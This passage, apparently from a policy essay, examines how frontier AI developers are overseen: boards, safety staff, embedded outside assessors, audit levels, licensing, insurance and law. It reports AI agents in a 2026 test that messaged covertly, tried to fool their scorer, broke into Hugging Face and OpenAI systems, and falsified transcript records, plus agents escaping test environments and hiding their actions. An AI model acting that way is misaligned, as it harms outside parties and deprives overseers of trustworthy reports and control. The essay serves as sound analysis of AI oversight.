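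OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are accurate, employees identified a gap that the company could have closed, but they had no power to make the company close it.

### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power than any of these bodies. It controlled the company through the non-profit and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so that month, reportedly because directors believed he had misled them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 percent of staff then signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who left.

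Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that employees had no confidential way to give investigators information.

The reversal was arguably a useful check on the board, which had given the public little explanation for a drastic decision. But the board's legal power had little effect once the staff threatened to leave, because the company could hardly operate without them. Many employees were also about to sell shares, which gave them a financial reason to want stability. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

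### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

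The argument for the change is that one careful developer's pause does little good if its rivals carry on, and may leave less careful developers with the most advanced models. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder exception for similar reasons. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, OpenAI announces the reduction, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

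Anthropic's exception is a serious weakness. A developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so a pledge that lapses then gives the public little protection.

The change also tested Anthropic's internal checks. Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to approve revisions after consulting the trust, and neither prevented this one. They may have found the argument about competition convincing, but the trust works in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any trustee objected. A body like the one Yoshino and Lemos propose could have held Anthropic to its original promise, or at least published its reasons for accepting the change.

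### The dismissal of three safety employees

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He and Balesni worked on ways to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. All three had raised concerns about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

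*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the investigation that led to the dismissals. On 1 September a news site published details of Astra's supposed design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the break-in. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

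Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they were the source of the leak. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the METR investigation, and that Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. They write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

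They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence.

OpenAI replied in a published note from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only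 reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and the dismissed employees have an interest in defending their conduct. The company has not published its evidence, and Korbak says in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that nobody gave him reasons in writing. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether OpenAI dismissed the employees for breaching confidentiality, for criticism, or for both.

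In either case, the dismissals could discourage employees from speaking to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so. He is not neutral, but employees who do not know which conversations are allowed have good reason to avoid them. The members of Congress asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss employees for sharing safety information.

A reviewer whom management did not appoint could examine the confidential evidence and say publicly whether it justified the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could do this, since it can already demand reports. Requiring the committee's consent before OpenAI dismissed senior safety staff would go further, giving them some of the job security Katyal wanted for civil servants.

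### Appointment and motive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls furthest short of Madison's conditions. Executives appoint its members, can decline to reappoint them, and can ignore their advice. The Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust are more independent, but independence alone does not give them a motive to resist. Madison expected office-holders to defend their powers because they wanted to keep them. A trustee with no shares loses no money by delaying a model, but also gains little from fighting executives and shareholders. The main remaining motives are conscience, professional reputation and fear of blame for a disaster.

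Executives who control a safety team's resources can weaken it as an internal check without firing anyone. A team that needs their permission to run its tests is not fully independent of them. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in 2024 and complained, as Transformer reports, that it had been "struggling for compute".

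Employees also have leverage, because a developer cannot easily replace all its researchers. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to get their chief executive reinstated. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them signed a petition in 2026 in favour of pacing AI development. Employees acting together might therefore restrain executives more effectively than a committee that executives appoint. But they have no regular procedure for doing so, and many of them own shares, which gives them a reason to favour growth. Their leverage would also shrink if AI systems took over more of the research.

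## Outside assessors of AI companies

An outside assessor has less power over executives than a board does, but it can usually publish its findings, whereas executives can overrule an employee's objection in private. But where no law requires an audit, the developer decides whether to invite an assessor, what the assessor may see, and for how long.

Until 2026, most outside assessors tested particular models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them apply their own methods. With GPT-5, these teams examined whether the model would deceive people or undermine oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work. Such tests can uncover dangerous behaviour, but they reveal little about how the company trains, monitors and uses the model.

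### Rivals as assessors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to talk them out of their rules, invented facts, or schemed against their users. Anthropic put OpenAI's models through long, high-stakes simulations. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than one of its own models, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developer intended.

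A rival has the skill for this work and nothing to lose by finding a competitor's faults. It also brings different tests, and Anthropic argued that designing test situations involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Anthropic published a result favouring its competitor, which is some evidence of good faith. But each company knew that the other was testing its models too, which gave both a reason to be polite, as audit firms may have had when they reviewed one another. Neither examined the other's unreleased models or internal practices. The results also appeared after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so they described older products.

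### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, outsiders investigated a serious failure inside a developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July some of them, mostly agents with impossible tasks, began to leave each other messages in it.

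Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that scored the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to find, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built that check.

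On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents took part even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. The investigators found false entries, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into other systems for two months without anyone at the company realising. They also entered a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some internal data.

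### An investigation from scope to publication

An outside assessment usually starts with an agreement on scope. The developer then grants access, and the assessors run tests and interview staff. They write a draft, the developer comments on it and redacts confidential material, and the assessors publish. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research describe the terms of their assessment, which gave the public an unusually detailed view of these steps.

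The scope of an investigation determines which questions outside assessors can answer. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's response, and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but could not judge how well OpenAI had handled it.

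Access depends on time as well as documents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They had questions about how OpenAI had compiled its data, so it invited them back for two days in early August. After they pointed out that the data was still incomplete, OpenAI invited them for two more days in the middle of the month and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning.

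Until the third visit, the investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, when it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had less data and published that mistake.

Most assessments test a model by giving it tasks that might bring out dangerous abilities or behaviour. Here the investigators also had a record of real behaviour to search, far more than three people could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected one. Wijk told reporters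 that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

Interviews help outsiders understand the material they are examining and learn what else exists. OpenAI's staff answered the investigators' questions while still conducting their own investigation, and the company's understanding changed as the outsiders worked. With only a written record, the investigators would have had to guess how the company had collected it.

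After OpenAI commented on the draft, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents affected their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding. But as Tirole recognised, a reward need not be money, and another invitation is a reward for a non-profit that studies AI companies. METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

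OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. To help readers judge the effect of the redactions, the investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps the report points out. Readers cannot see the removed material to check this.

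The investigators published a 91-page report on 26 August, and OpenAI released its own the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report covers the whole incident, while the investigators' report concentrates on how the agents worked together. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand or checked its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The public's information about OpenAI's conduct before and after the attack therefore comes from OpenAI and advisers it engaged.

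The outside investigators still added a good deal. OpenAI had itself revealed the message board, but it first said in July that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They also documented the attempts to falsify transcripts, which matter to any developer that relies on transcripts to monitor its models.

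METR wants investigations to have a broader scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish what happened and then trace the misbehaviour to its causes, if necessary by running the models involved and examining their training data. OpenAI had excluded the earlier incidents in training from the investigation, so it dealt much more with what happened than with the causes.

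### How much an auditor can conclude

An audit report can use the same words whether it is based on a week of reading or a year of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four assurance levels in January 2026, so that readers could tell how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

At Level 1, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the developer provides. They can conclude that the developer's claims about that system are consistent with the evidence they saw, but the developer may have left out something important. Brundage and colleagues consider this level close to the best existing practice.

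At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company's practices as well as the system. This lets them check more of the developer's statements for themselves and draw firmer conclusions about whether the company does what it claims. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

At Level 3, auditors need deeper and longer-lasting access, and can conclude with high confidence that they have not missed a major problem. At Level 4, verification is continuous and has to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Governments could rely on this assurance in a treaty. Both levels are goals for the future, partly because some of the methods they need do not exist yet.

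The Hugging Face investigation fits Level 1 best. The investigators read raw records, which many assessors never see, but they had only six days and used a dataset OpenAI assembled. Their work supports strong conclusions about what the agents wrote to each other, but it cannot establish that OpenAI has disclosed every serious incident.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents that developers use internally could act against them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March and published the report in May. It collected 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from a test environment or hiding what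 they had done. METR stated that, beyond what the report noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

Each company has less influence over the assessor when four take part in the same exercise. If one objects to a harsh finding, METR can still work with the other three, and a company that drops out draws attention to itself. The report also covered only one month. The attack on Hugging Face four months later involved an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. Assessors who visit once a year would miss many such models.

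METR has shown that it will publish unfavorable findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic still invited METR back that summer.

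### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted them to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reports that as late as 5 October negotiators for both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion was to have employees watch them work.

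Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

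UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where examiners work permanently on the premises. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or make them leave, and the examiners' agency can give it orders.

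METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started there, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. An evaluator may move up, and Anthropic has already offered to consider this for SecureBio after its review. Such a system lets the company learn which evaluators it can trust with its secrets, but it also gives those in the lower tiers a reason to please the company, which decides whether they move up.

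Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. Another security consultant, John Strand, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had asked for. Both can be right, because effective oversight needs wide access and enough people to use it.

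### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It gave each organisation a separate task.

- Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether the models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers are looking for unwanted behaviour during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
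- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI and METR also plan a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after training, to see what they miss.

Apollo will assess a broad worry by testing four specific claims. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo can compare the first with training data and records of changes to the training, but it needs monitoring records to assess the third.

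The terms differ from Anthropic's most sharply on whom the assessors may talk to.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and its four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and documents, depending on the task; no internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx |
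| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | OpenAI approves employees in advance for Apollo and Transluce; assessors can ask for others |
| Control of publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | For Apollo, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
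| Funding | METR lives on donations and takes no payment, but accepts free use of models | METR takes no payment; Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task resembles contract work |

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the company they assess, for instance by holding none of its shares and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

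### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that these terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

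This restriction may do the most damage. An assessor who reads only what the developer selects has to know what to ask for, and an engineer who talks freely can tell them. Employees with something awkward to report are also the least likely to want OpenAI in the conversation, especially after the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

Apollo also faces a limit on what it can publish from interviews. For example, if an engineer on the approved list mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as in the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but readers may not find out what information was left out.

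Mother Jones reports that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

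OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can use a procedure to get statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

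The two sides are partly describing different things. OpenAI's assessors can examine unreleased models, source code and training data that outsiders have rarely seen, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. For a narrow technical question, this access may provide better evidence than the freedom to talk informally with staff. It still falls short of what Altman promised, because assessors with an approved list of contacts cannot follow a problem from one team to another as employees can. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the choice of assessors and considers their investigations valuable, but concludes that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's commitment, perhaps temporarily.

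ITPro notes that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with further embedded work to follow. Without common standards, each developer can decide what counts as progress. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The deepest outside assessment so far concerned a claim Anthropic had made about itself. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, each new model arrives sooner and the company has less time to check it. Anthropic's scaling policy therefore contains a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that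 happens in its own AI development.

Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement. In September it published a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

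METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement separate from the embedded programme. In a report on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own index of test results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

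The September figure lies at the bottom of that interval, and Anthropic had presented it as a minimum, so METR did not contradict the system card. But a reader of the card alone could reasonably have thought the company was well short of doubling its pace. A later card, for the smaller model Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times. METR explained that its number was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

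METR was more critical of the August report. It compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

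Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is harder to settle. As Rodriguez describes it, the threshold concerns only the speedup caused by AI, and other things may also have made research faster. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, a simple calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.8 times, which is just under the threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than that gap. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

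In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, an outside assessor, treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that its own index might exaggerate progress, since the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

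### What readers could not check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research and much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate. METR reported that it had seen no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment, for reasons readers cannot determine. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than it would like.

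Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in secrecy because it was about to sell shares to the public.

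In May and August, METR could assure readers that the redactions had removed nothing important apart from gaps it pointed out, but in November it could not. This is partly because of the subject, since a developer most wants to keep the causes of fast progress from its rivals. Closer access will probably keep producing this result, because it leads assessors to the material that developers are least willing to publish.

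A second assessor could examine the redacted evidence that readers cannot see. Like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, it could repeat part of the work, under the same duty of confidence as METR, and publish only whether it agreed with METR. So far Anthropic has given its highest level of access only to METR, and a second assessor would also need the company's invitation.

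## Who appoints, pays and empowers the outside overseer

An assessor can examine a developer uninvited only if something other than a contract gives it authority. A state can license private assessors, create a public regulator, or require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake checks the developers. These arrangements differ in who chooses the overseer, who pays it, and what it can do about a dangerous model.

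| Source of authority | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What it can compel | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer | The developer, or the assessor's donors | Only what the contract promises | Nothing |
| State licence | Usually the developer, from those the state has licensed | Usually the developer | Access and records, if the law makes verification compulsory | A release, but only if the law requires a certificate |
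| Public regulator | The government, under a statute | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Documents, answers and access to models, as the statute allows | A release or a model in use, if the statute allows |
| Insurer | The developer, from the insurers willing to cover it | The developer, through premiums | Information and safeguards, as conditions of cover | A release, but only if the law requires insurance |

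When oversight rests on a contract, the developer decides almost entirely who the overseer is, how it is paid and what powers it has. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Nothing suggests that the partnership has affected Accenture's judgement, but the firm could lose partnership business as well as its evaluation fee if it publishes something Anthropic dislikes.

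### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of regulatory markets. As AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains, developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which a government would license and hold accountable for safety. A government might decide, for example, that no model on sale may help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Each regulator would write its own tests and rules to reach that goal, and each developer would choose a regulator and follow its rules. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients missed the goal.

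Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls his version of outside oversight private governance and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned it into model legislation. Under Fathom's proposal, a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers against public safety goals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme in which participating developers earn a mark of trust and a clearer legal position, but Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks. It also wants verifiers to test the AI models as well as confirm that developers do what they claim.

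The argument for both versions is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that any detailed rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep their methods current.

Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. Hadfield relies on the government to remove bad regulators, which works best when failures are common enough to count. If two garages inspect cars, the government can compare how often the cars each one passed break down. But if no model has yet caused a catastrophe, a careless verifier has the same record as a careful one. Fathom itself thinks a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory checks on catastrophic risk.

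A verifier that finds a dangerous model needs someone to act on the finding. Fathom compares three proposals from June 2026. Under a draft federal bill, verifiers would alert the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI proposed only an advisory role for the government.

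*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal provision by provision. The proposal would require testing by a federal body before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the testers missed their deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if the testers had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

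### When developers hire their own referees

The AI Frontiers essay objects that under most of these schemes the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. A licence can keep out incompetent firms, but those that qualify still compete for the same few customers. Gujarat's pollution auditors were officially certified, but many still filed false reports for the factories that paid them. Auditors can also face pressure that doesn't involve payment. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

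AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer can lose its own money if it misjudges a risk. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $20 million a year to cover claims of up to $500 million. If the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 percent, it expects to pay out $5 million a year. If a new model raises the chance to 5 percent, the expected payout rises to $25 million, more than the premium. The insurer then has reason to demand better safeguards, charge more or refuse cover. A verifier on a fixed fee would earn the same whether or not it noticed the change. Insurance thus applies Tirole's point that a checker is more useful when its pay depends on an outcome that appears later.

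Insurers have done this kind of work before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now check German cars and medical devices.

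A boiler explosion caused limited damage, but the damage from an AI disaster could far exceed any insurer's cover. An insurer whose cover is capped at $500 million would pay no more for an accident that caused $50 billion of damage than for one that caused $500 million, so it would have no financial reason to care about the other 99 percent of the harm. The insurer also pays only when the developer is legally liable, and Koivula and Tlaie consider clear liability laws necessary for insurance to work.

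Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers govern them, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. This analysis mostly concerns companies that use AI. A law could require the few companies that develop frontier models to open their records to insurers, but insurers would still need experts to read them, probably the same ones who now work as evaluators.

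Pooled funding keeps expert assessors but stops developers from choosing them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. In 2025, when the proposal was written, a contribution of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million. That would cover the computing for 25 to 125 investigations like METR's into the Hugging Face attack, at $400,000 each, excluding salaries.

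This design resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that factories there had to take part. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to start the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would solve this, as it largely does for the board that inspects American audit firms.

Some developers might also accept audits that no law requires. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that large customers, insurers or investors could insist on audits before buying from a developer or backing it. But customers care most about whether a product works and is safe for them to use, so they have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

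### What the law required by late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Public money pays for this work, and the Commission does not need a developer's invitation to do it.

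Its authority is weaker before a model reaches the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before then. A regulator whose main power is to remove products from sale may have little control over what a developer does internally, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the law sets a high threshold for such incidents and that Illinois and New York have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the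 state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

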